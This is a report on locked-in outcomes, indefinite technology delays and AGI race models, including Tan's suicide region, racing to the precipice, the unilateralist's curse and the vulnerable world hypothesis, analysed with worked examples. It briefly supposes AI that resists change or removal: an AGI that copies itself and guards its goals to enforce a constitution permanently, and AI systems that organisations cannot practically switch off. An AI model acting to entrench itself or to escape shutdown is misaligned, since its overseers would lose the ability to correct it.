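Humanity can survive and still lose the ability to choose. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses the term "lock-in" for a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or one that leads almost inevitably to such a state. A set of values, an institution or a distribution of power may be locked in. Forethought judges, without a calculated estimate, that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

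It describes two main routes. In the first, someone gives an AGI the job of enforcing a constitution. Unlike human officials, who die and change their minds, a digital system could copy itself exactly, store the copies in many places, and check its goals against an earlier version. The second route is the division of space. If a group that holds a star system can defend it even against a much stronger attacker, the first group to arrive may keep it indefinitely.

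Temporary power can become permanent. In one of Forethought's examples, a dictator secures ten years in office, uses them to gain another twenty, and in that time obtains an AGI that makes the regime permanent. A country that had planned to revisit a decision after the dictator's first ten years would never be able to.

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that such events are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive. He expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value (how widely possible futures differ in value), mostly through causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. He does not claim to be confident about this.

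Preventing extinction can cause lock-in. Forethought imagines that terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone, and that governments could remove the danger by forming a strong world government. This would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce cultural variety, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If the future is otherwise worth 100, refusing the world government is worth 99 and forming it is worth 95. A planner who considered only existential risk would form it without making this comparison, because a loss of 5 per cent is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. The figures are invented, and a high enough risk of terrorism would reverse the answer.

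Dependence can remove the option to stop using a technology, even if nobody seizes power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers what happens once finance, medicine or logistics rely on an AI system. An organisation may keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch the system off, but still find this very hard because it has no workable alternative. The people who knew how to do the work may have left. Independent fallback systems, staff who keep their skills, and rehearsed procedures for switching over all make stopping easier, but they cost money every year, even if nobody ever uses them.

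### Delays that never end

Decision-makers could also make the opposite mistake and continue a delay after it has served its purpose. Bostrom worries that a pause in AI development, presented as a brief moratorium, could become a "de facto permaban", or that governments could keep extending it without declaring it permanent. He thinks this is more likely if the pause comes from a political movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He describes two ways a pause could become permanent even if everyone involved wants to launch superintelligence eventually.

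People discount the immediate future much more steeply than the distant future, a pattern economists call hyperbolic discounting. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate would have to be about 50 per cent a minute to explain the hesitation.

Suppose that launching a technology has an immediate cost of 10, in danger and upheaval, and later benefits of 15. Each year of delay costs 1. Someone who weighed every year equally would launch today and gain 5, since waiting a year would leave only 4. But suppose the planner counts everything after today at half its value. Launching today then looks like −10 + 7.5 = −2.5, while launching next year looks like half of 4, or 2. The planner sincerely intends to launch next year. When next year comes, the sums are the same, and the planner puts it off again. (These figures are this report's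 own.)

Bostrom's other mechanism does not depend on such inconsistency. The people with influence over a launch are usually neither very old nor very ill, so it may suit them to wait for decades. By the time they are old enough to want a launch, younger people have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait.

This cannot happen in the simple timing formula from the previous section, because that formula keeps each person's chance of dying constant over time. A successor with the same prospects would accept the same risk and launch on the date the predecessor had planned. The mechanism depends on people in their forties facing little danger of death now and much more later. It also weakens as safety improves, because eventually even a young decision-maker has little to gain from waiting.

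Bostrom thinks that competition would probably prevent endless postponement, because somebody would go ahead. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with wide discretion over timing. These are also the actors best able to enforce a delay.

### Binding the people who decide later

A government that distrusts its successors can try to bind them, at the risk of binding better-informed people to a worse decision. Suppose the present government can forbid a launch after a failed test, but doesn't know whether its successor will be the careful or the careless government described earlier. Without the rule, a careful successor would investigate each failure and correctly recognise every false alarm. The rule would therefore lose 9.8 under a careful successor, in benefits from safe technologies that failed the test, and gain 54.8 under a careless one. By this report's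 calculation, the rule is worth having if the chance of a careless successor is above about 15 per cent. This assumes that a careless government would obey the rule and could not repeal it, which may be the hardest part to arrange.

A rule can also set in advance the conditions under which a launch goes ahead. This helps with the swimmer's problem, because a planner who is reluctant to launch today is willing to commit to launching next year. Bostrom finds conditions based on safety standards attractive in theory but doubts that anyone could specify them precisely enough. People who write such conditions early know the least about the technology and may choose a test that measures the wrong thing.

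Expiry dates make it harder for a decision to become permanent through neglect. Forethought suggests that major treaties, especially those on space and on the rights of digital beings, should require explicit reauthorisation, and that any ban on acquiring resources in space should be temporary. Expiry dates help less with Bostrom's successive groups, because each group could renew the restriction for its own reasons. A deadlocked parliament can also let a restriction lapse while the danger remains.

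Dividing authority among several bodies protects against one bad decision-maker, but which mistakes it prevents depends on what the bodies must agree on. Suppose that two bodies each have a 20 per cent chance of approving a dangerous technology and a 20 per cent chance of refusing a safe one, and that they err independently. If both must approve a launch, a dangerous technology gets through only 4 per cent of the time, but they block a safe one 36 per cent of the time. If either can approve a launch alone, a dangerous technology gets through 36 per cent of the time, and they block a safe one 4 per cent of the time. A government could require both to approve a launch for the first few years, and after that require both to approve any further delay. That would guard against a permanent ban, but from then on one mistaken body could let a dangerous technology through. If the two bodies read the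 same reports, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second would add little protection.

Voting adds another difficulty. In *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, Messner and Polborn (2012) model voters who can adopt a project now or postpone the decision. They find that the best rule requires more than a simple majority. But such a rule can also make voters less cautious at first, so that they immediately adopt a project that a simple majority would have postponed. One reason could be that voters who expect to struggle to assemble a large majority later act while they have one. Society may even be better off without the option to postpone, because a voter who agrees to wait leaves the later choice to a majority that may want something else. A single investor is never better off without the option, because the same person makes both choices.

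All these rules leave some room for a later change of mind, but advanced AI might remove it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that AI could let countries make irrevocable commitments, such as a promise to retaliate against an attack even at great cost to themselves. They also imagine a religious believer who uses brain technology to make losing the faith much harder and never chooses to undo the change. A government could use an irrevocable commitment to stop a reckless successor from launching a dangerous technology, but the commitment would still block the launch if people later learned how to make the technology safe.

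## Can a country or company wait when a rival may go first?

An extra choice cannot make a single government worse off, but it can leave two rivals both worse off. Suppose two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to deploy a new technology. The payoffs are invented, and A's is listed first in each cell.

| | B refrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −30, 20 |
| **A deploys** | 20, −30 | −10, −10 |

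Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to deploy a dangerous technology. If B refrains, A gets 20 by deploying and 0 by refraining. If B deploys, A gets −10 by deploying and −30 by refraining. A therefore does better by deploying, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both deploy, and each ends up with −10, which is worse than the 0 each had before anyone invented the technology.

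A can already refuse to deploy, but if it refuses alone, its payoff falls from −10 to −30, so this ability is worth nothing to it. A binding joint refusal would leave only the first cell, where each country gets 0 instead of −10, so it is worth 10 to each. A promise alone would not achieve this, because each country could gain 20 by breaking its promise while the other kept to it. An enforced penalty of more than 20 for deploying would work, since each country would then do better by refraining, whatever the other did.

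A unilateral option is an ability to stop that one country can use alone, and a joint option is one that works only if several countries stop together. In this example, only the joint option has value.

### Rivals who wait for each other

The table leaves out timing, which economists study with option games. In these games, an investor waits until a project looks good enough, as in Dixit and Pindyck's rule, but a rival may invest first.

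*Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) models two firms that can each start a research project for the same patent, whose value varies randomly. A firm that starts a project cannot recover the cost, does not know when it will succeed, and gets nothing if the other firm succeeds first.

Fear of preemption may lead one firm to start early and the other to follow later, or both firms may hold back for a long time and then start together. A firm that starts first gains a lead, but it also makes its rival join the race sooner, so it may prefer that the race not begin. Weeds compares firms that hold back to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone starts to sprint.

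More uncertainty about the patent's value makes joint delay more likely, and a larger advantage from starting first makes it less likely. This report applied Weeds's formulas to an example with an interest rate of 4 per cent, a patent value with no trend and 20 per cent volatility, and a project that takes ten years on average to succeed. A firm with no rival would wait until the patent was worth 2.8 times the cost of the project. With a rival, the first firm would start at about 1.6 times the cost, not far above the 1.4 times at which a lone firm would break even.

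If volatility is 40 per cent, a firm with no rival would wait until the patent was worth 5.2 times the cost. Two rivals can both hold back until it is worth 9.0 times the cost, in which case competition makes them wait longer. But if a project takes only one year on average to succeed, starting first is a much bigger advantage, and one firm will invest before the other even at this higher volatility. In the extreme case, Weeds finds that preemption removes the value of waiting entirely, and the first firm invests as soon as it expects to break even.

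Waiting can therefore still be valuable when a rival may go first. But in Weeds's model, firms can lose only what they spend on research, and a failed project harms nobody else.

### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone

Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a race between two countries to deploy AGI, in which failure harms both. A revised version appeared in May 2026 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the model, the first country to deploy is the leader, and the other is the follower.

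Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, and I the leader's cost of deploying it. Let D be the loss to each country in a catastrophe, and S the follower's share of V. The payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs because a catastrophe would ruin both countries. A country prefers leading to following when the first payoff is larger than the second. Subtracting one from the other makes the catastrophe cancel out, and leading is better when:

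V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

Tan calls the right-hand side the preemption threshold. There is also a survival threshold, above which the leader can expect to gain from deploying compared with a world in which nobody deploys:

V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Suppose that the follower gets none of the benefit, the chance of safety is 80 per cent, the cost of deploying (I) is 10 and the damage to each country if the technology proves unsafe (D) is 1,000, so the expected damage is 200. Each country would rather deploy than come second if the benefit to the leader (V) is above the preemption threshold of 10/0.8 = 12.5, but it expects to gain by deploying only if V is above the survival threshold of (10 + 200)/0.8 = 262.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region. If V is 100, the leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 10 = −130 and the follower's is −200, whereas both would get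 0 if neither deployed.

A worse catastrophe makes the suicide region larger. If D doubles to 2,000, the survival threshold rises to 512.5, but the preemption threshold stays at 12.5. Tan therefore expects that a limited AI disaster alone would not slow the race, even if it convinced everyone that a full catastrophe would be worse than they had thought.

The countries also lose what they could have gained by waiting. In Tan's model, the chance of safety rises with time spent on research. Suppose it reaches 80 per cent after 16 years and 96 per cent after 32. If both countries waited the extra 16 years and V was still 100, the leader's payoff would rise from −130 to 46 and the follower's from −200 to −40. Together they would gain 6 from deployment instead of losing 330.

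The catastrophe cancels out only because both countries suffer it equally. *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model of a race for AI supremacy, assumes instead that a disaster harms only the developer that ignored safety. If that were true in Tan's example, the follower's payoff would be 0, and neither country would want to lead until V reached 262.5.

### Racing because the rival seems less careful

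Tan also considers a country that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If the follower gets nothing, the advantage of leading becomes:

π(self) × V − I + D × [π(self) − π(rival)]

The last term is the "saviour premium", the harm that a country expects to prevent by deploying before a less careful rival. Suppose a country puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 per cent and its rival's at 79 per cent. If a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, the premium is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which covers the cost of deploying. The country would want to go first even if AGI had almost no other value. A worse potential catastrophe now gives the country more reason to race.

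Tan argues that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their pace by claiming to be more careful than their rivals, but they cannot all be right. The formula also implies that a country that knew it was less careful should hold back. If its own chance of safety was 70 per cent and its rival's was 80 per cent, it should let the rival lead unless V was above about 157.

Racing may also reduce the safety advantage that was supposed to justify it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much safety research measures how dangerous systems have become. These measurements are much less useful if a developer cannot slow down after a bad result. Competition also gives developers a reason to move people and computing power from safety research to making systems more capable.

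### What if holding back might stop the technology?

Tan's follower faces the full risk of catastrophe because the model assumes that, if one country holds back, the other will deploy anyway. This report tested what happens without that assumption. Let q be the stopping probability, the chance that if one country declines the technology, nobody else deploys it either. In the example, a country that holds back gets 0 with probability q and −200 otherwise, which is −200(1 − q) on average. A country that leads gets 0.8V − 210. Leading is therefore better only if:

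0.8V − 10 > 200q

If V is 100, the left side is 70. A country should then deploy only if it thinks the chance that its restraint would stop the technology, q, is below 35 per cent.

| Stopping probability | Deploy only if V is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 |
| 10% | 37.5 |
| 35% | 100 |
| 50% | 137.5 |
| 100% | 262.5 |

The first and last rows are Tan's preemption and survival thresholds. Tan contrasts the AGI race with a nuclear standoff. In a standoff, a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In this calculation, the stopping probability is 100 per cent for the standoff and zero for Tan's AGI race.

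Whenever q is above zero, a worse catastrophe gives a country more reason to hold back. If D is 10,000 instead of 1,000 and V is still 100, a country should hold back if its restraint has even a 3.5 per cent chance of stopping the technology. Tan's result that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference therefore holds only when restraint has no chance of working.

The calculation also assumes that the countries gain nothing by waiting together. If each gained 20 by doing so, perhaps because they could deploy a safer system later, the critical value of q would fall from 35 to about 32 per cent.

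Tan defends the assumption that the rival will deploy by arguing that the race is already under way. The assumption may be right, but it depends on how the United States and China would respond to each other's restraint, which the model does not test. Both countries' heavy spending on AI shows that they are racing now, but it is weaker evidence of what either would do if the other stopped.

### A problem of trust

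At V = 100, each of Tan's countries would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too, because deploying alone would give it −130 instead of 0. This makes Tan's example a trust dilemma once each country's choice can depend on the other's. The table at the start of this section shows a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each country does better by deploying whatever the other does.

Each country then does what it expects the other to do, so both waiting and both rushing to deploy first are stable outcomes. Trust is enough to keep both waiting only while V is below 262.5. Above that, a country would gain from deploying even if its rival was certain to wait, though the rival would still lose.

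*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that artificial superintelligence presents a trust dilemma of this kind. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. The paper argues that these same assumptions make racing self-defeating, because it would increase the risks of great-power war, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also rejects the usual comparison.

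*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models countries that choose whether to cooperate before a race begins. According to Tan's summary, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding existential risks that build up over time to a model could create conditions for cooperation. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have not yet started racing. But a race already under way could still end if each country would stop when it trusted the other to stop.

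*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) bases its case for a moratorium on self-interest. It assumes that a country that races has an 85 per cent level of safety, compared with 100 per cent under a moratorium. Racing improves a country's chance of winning, but by less when the technology is more uncertain. If the winner's advantage is modest, a country may do better to accept a higher chance of coming second than to risk a disaster.

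The models above mostly treat deployment as a single decision. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Once the more advanced firm's technology advances beyond what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper was prompted by a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development.

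For intermediate levels of risk, the model has one equilibrium in which the firms keep racing and another in which they slow down. In the second, equally advanced firms pause when their technology is slightly ahead of safety but race when it is far ahead. This may be because going further adds little risk once a firm is already far beyond the safe level. If so, an agreement to slow down is easiest to keep before the firms reach that point. Faster safety research does not remove the racing equilibrium, even when safety improves almost as fast as the firms can develop the technology, so they would still need some reason to expect restraint from each other.

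### Making the leader pay

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and proposes that a regulator make the leader liable for an unsafe launch. If the leader alone has to pay an extra amount in a catastrophe, that cost does not cancel out. With no prize for the follower, the preemption threshold becomes:

[I + (1 − π) × liability] / π

The 2025 draft gives the wrong minimum for this liability. Its formula, S × [I + (1 − π)D]/(1 − S), equals zero when the follower gets nothing, but zero liability would leave the threshold at 12.5, well below the survival threshold of 262.5. Setting the draft's two thresholds equal gives a required liability of D, or 1,000 in the example.

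The 2026 version drops the faulty formula and sets a stricter target. A planner who counted both countries' losses would deploy only if V was above (10 + 400)/0.8 = 512.5. Raising the preemption threshold to that level requires a liability of 2D, or 2,000.

Nobody could collect this money after an existential catastrophe, so Tan suggests that the leader pay a deposit beforehand and forfeit it for deploying AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a catastrophe follows. The deposit can be smaller than the liability in the formula, which the leader pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe. That has a 20 per cent chance in the example. By this report's calculation, a deposit of 400 that is always lost after an uncertified launch has the same effect as a liability of 2,000.

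Even two-fifths of the cost of global ruin would be far more than any company or government could pay. Tan accepts that no one could deposit the full amount, but argues that a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold and that liability is most useful for severe accidents that people survive. A government can also require a deposit only from companies within its borders, and no authority can require one from the United States and China.

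### Sharing the gains

Another remedy is to make losing the race less bad for the loser. Tan draws on the windfall clause, a proposal that AI developers commit in advance to share very large profits. In the example, sharing removes the suicide region only if the follower gets at least (1 − π)D/[I + 2(1 − π)D] = 200/410, or about 49 per cent, of the gains.

Giving the follower less than half of the gains raises the preemption threshold surprisingly little, from 12.5 to 25 if it gets a quarter and to 62.5 if it gets 40 per cent. With an equal split, neither country would want to lead, because the leader would pay the full cost of deploying for the same share of the gains. That would end the race, but it could also leave a safe technology unused while each country waited for the other to pay for it.

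A promise to share the gains from AGI is hard to rely on if AGI would give its owner the power to break that promise. Sharing is therefore more plausible for profits, which a court can divide, than for military dominance, which in Tan's account is the main driver of the race.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) extends Tan's payoffs to any number of developers and considers an intermediary that helps them cooperate. It concludes that cooperation that speeds up deployment increases the total expected damage unless the developers pay a fee that reflects the harm.

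### Checking on a rival

Verification could restore the value of waiting by showing a country that its rival is still far from being able to deploy. The country could then take its time and apply the survival threshold. Tan suggests monitoring the hardware used to develop AI and requiring independent safety audits.

The same monitoring could be dangerous near the end of a race. A country that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush to deploy its own unsafe system first. Tan calls this "breakout" and recommends combining verification with shared gains, so that a trailing country has less to fear from losing.

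Verification might also make stopping more likely, although Tan does not model this. If one country can see that the other has stopped, it no longer has to guess whether its own restraint is useless.

### Cutting corners to win

In Tan's model, countries choose when to deploy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models how much safety developers give up in order to win. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

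A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount. For each unit of safety that it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*, so the gain is *se*/μ. But if the team would have won anyway, it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it 1/*n* per unit. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and cost are equal:

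s = μ/(en)

If this is 1 or more, they choose full safety. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because capability then decides the race and cutting corners helps less.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from their formulas.

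| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Lower enmity always makes the race safer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging teams. Merging usually helps because it leaves fewer competitors, but it can increase the risk when teams know only their own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. If μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent.

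Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the circumstances. If two teams have enmity of 0.5 and μ is also 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 per cent when each knows only its own capability and 67 per cent when each knows both.

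When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team with a lead of 1 takes no risks. This fits Tan's account, in which verification calms a race when it reveals a wide gap and makes it more dangerous when it reveals a narrow one. Armstrong and colleagues say that secrecy could reduce the danger in some races but can also damage the trust that teams need to reach an agreement.

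A worse disaster makes competitors more careful in *Racing to the Precipice* but not in Tan's basic model. In *Racing to the Precipice*, enmity depends on how bad losing is compared with a disaster. If a team values its own success at 100, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −100, enmity is 0.5. If the disaster is worth −1,000 instead, enmity falls to about 0.09. With two teams, μ of 2 and everyone's capability public, the chance of disaster then falls from 23 to about 4 per cent. This happens because each team can make its own AI safer by being more careful, whereas in Tan's basic model AGI is equally dangerous whichever country deploys it.

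Like lower enmity, sharing gains can make teams more careful, because it makes a rival's success less bad for them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model by Armstrong and colleagues to study such sharing. But in this model, neither sharing nor lower enmity lets anyone decline the technology. Even a team that chooses full safety is still trying to build the AI, and one of the teams always builds it first.

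## What if any one of many actors can go ahead?

In a race, a country may deploy a dangerous technology because it fears coming second or thinks it is safer than its rival. Even if nobody gained by going first and everyone wanted what is best for the world, someone might still deploy the technology, because people disagree about how dangerous it is and only one of them has to act.

### The unilateralist's curse

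The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a risky act to happen too often when any one of many well-meaning actors can do it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a hypothetical example in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth estimates that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the temperature falls by almost one degree for everyone.

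If each of *n* actors independently has a probability *p* of going ahead, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table sets *p* at 5 per cent. Its last column gives the stopping probability from the previous section, which is the chance that nobody else goes ahead if one actor declines.

| Actors | Chance that someone goes ahead | Stopping probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% |
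| 2 | 10% | 95% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 50 | 92% | 8% |

For the total risk to stay at 5 per cent with fifty actors, each could have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of going ahead.

The curse can also start a race. In the two-country example based on Tan's model, a country did better to deploy if the stopping probability was below 35 per cent. If each actor has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead, the stopping probability falls below that level once there are 22 actors. A country that would have held back if there were ten actors might deploy if there were 22, because it expects another actor to do so.

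Bostrom and colleagues derive the chance of going ahead from errors of judgement. Each actor's estimate is the act's true value plus a random error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, so nobody should act. One actor has a 16 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking the act worthwhile. With four actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 per cent. If the true value is −3, the chance that at least one of fifty actors goes ahead is only about 7 per cent.

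The danger therefore depends on how bad the act is relative to the size of people's errors. An existential catastrophe is extremely bad, but a small error about its probability can still reverse a decision. In the running example, going ahead is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below one in eleven, or about 9.1 per cent. If the evidence supports a 10 per cent chance, an actor who estimates 9 per cent will go ahead.

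Auctions have the same problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated what the item is worth. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else at the auction thought it was worth less. A large group's average estimate may be very accurate, but its highest estimate tends to get worse as the group grows. When anyone can launch a technology, whether it is launched depends on the highest estimate of its value.

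In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, thought a few could do little harm and imported a dozen or two, whose descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* ended that secrecy by working out the mechanism and publishing it. They thought the secrecy was shielding nuclear policy from public scrutiny, and publishing was less clearly a mistake than importing the rabbits.

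### When judgements are correlated

The 40 per cent and 92 per cent figures assume that actors make independent errors. If all ten actors relied on the same assessment and always reached the same conclusion, the chance that someone went ahead would be 5 per cent, the same as for one actor.

Real judgements are probably partly correlated. Suppose everyone reads the same safety study, which has a 10 per cent chance of being wrongly reassuring. Each actor has a 32 per cent chance of going ahead if the study is wrongly reassuring, and a 2 per cent chance otherwise. Each actor's overall chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance that someone goes ahead is about 26 per cent with ten actors and 67 per cent with fifty.

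Correlated judgements weaken the curse, but they also make it harder for a group to correct its members' mistakes. If ten actors make independent errors, the chance that six or more wrongly favour a launch is about three in a million. With the shared study, the chance is about six in a thousand. Voting therefore protects much less against a flawed study that everyone trusts than against one overly optimistic actor.

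The people able to launch a technology may also be more optimistic about it than most. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people cannot act only because they once judged the project a bad idea and stopped working on it. Those who remain would then tend to err in the same direction.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They suggest three ways of doing this.

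Actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This may resolve their disagreement, but people often still disagree after a full discussion. Sharing can also cause the harm they want to avoid if the dispute is about whether to publish dangerous information.

Actors who cannot talk to one another can each allow for the curse in their own estimates. They should ask how good the act would look if everyone else had judged against it, because their own decision makes a difference only in that case. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. This is difficult because each actor would have to know roughly how many others could act and how reliable everyone's estimates were.

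The last approach is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, for instance by obeying existing laws or holding a majority vote. If a vote is impossible, each actor can imagine one and go ahead only if most of the others would probably approve. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias, though probably nobody would accept it. Deciding who should vote is harder. An act may affect millions of people who could not have done it themselves, and a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result has a weak claim to take part.

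These remedies fail if enough actors ignore them. *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction* argues that persuading 90 per cent of creators to avoid dangerous work is not enough in the long run. If 90 per cent of fifty actors refrain, the other five still have a 23 per cent chance of producing a launch. With 500 actors, fifty remain, and the chance is back to 92 per cent.

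Critics also doubt that the curse has done much harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede conformity might not have improved history. Dissenters have often brought about progress that their contemporaries opposed. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have objected.

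Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra recklessness did them good. The historical record is also a poor guide to existential risk, because past societies survived their failures.

### When every actor has a veto

The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block a good technology. Suppose a launch needs the consent of ten governments and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly refusing. The chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again 40 per cent, and with fifty governments it is 92 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could leave the underworld only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members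 can veto a resolution.

A treaty that requires unanimous consent before a launch replaces a bias towards launching with a bias against it. Requiring eight approvals out of ten would largely avoid both biases. If errors are independent and each government is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the group would wrongly block a safe technology about 1 per cent of the time and would almost never approve a dangerous one. But a voting rule works only if governments that lose the vote cannot go ahead anyway.

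### Will every possible technology arrive eventually?

A refusal also has to hold as science in general advances. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

A line of research can become easier even while it is neglected. Better instruments and theories from other fields may open an indirect route to the same capability, or make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. In that case, funding decisions affect when the capability arrives but not whether it does.

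Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time. Or people might be able to develop some technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. A lasting refusal would be an example of the second, so the conjecture is a prediction that such refusals will fail and cannot by itself prove that they are impossible.

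Even if the conjecture is true, it gives no date, so a refusal could last for centuries. It also doesn't imply that people will use every capability they obtain. If a society cannot prevent knowledge of a dangerous technology forever, it will eventually need to control what people do with that knowledge to keep the option of declining.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is about whether people can keep the ability to decline or delay a technology. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

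Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so caused them great harm.

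Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This is less severe than an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology ever threatens extinction. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

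There are four ways the world could be vulnerable, and refusal fails for a different reason in each.

| Source of danger | Bostrom's example | Why refusal fails |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | One person or small group can act alone |
| Powerful states gain from destruction | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Each state fears that another will strike first |
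| Many people gain from slightly harmful acts | Global warming several times worse than the real kind | One person's restraint makes almost no difference |
| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Nobody knows there is a reason to refuse |

If a nuclear bomb had needed only household materials, the secret would not have lasted. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and tried to persuade colleagues not to publish related work. Had the bomb been that easy to make, he could have persuaded them only by explaining the danger, which would have spread the secret. If a government had closed university physics departments, many physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, and only nine states had nuclear weapons when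 Bostrom wrote.

He sees only limited promise in giving up technology. Stopping all invention would mean permanent stagnation, though avoiding particularly dangerous lines of research can make sense. A general solution would need much stronger policing within countries and effective global governance. His most extreme illustration is a device that everyone wears round the neck, with cameras and microphones that computers monitor for suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

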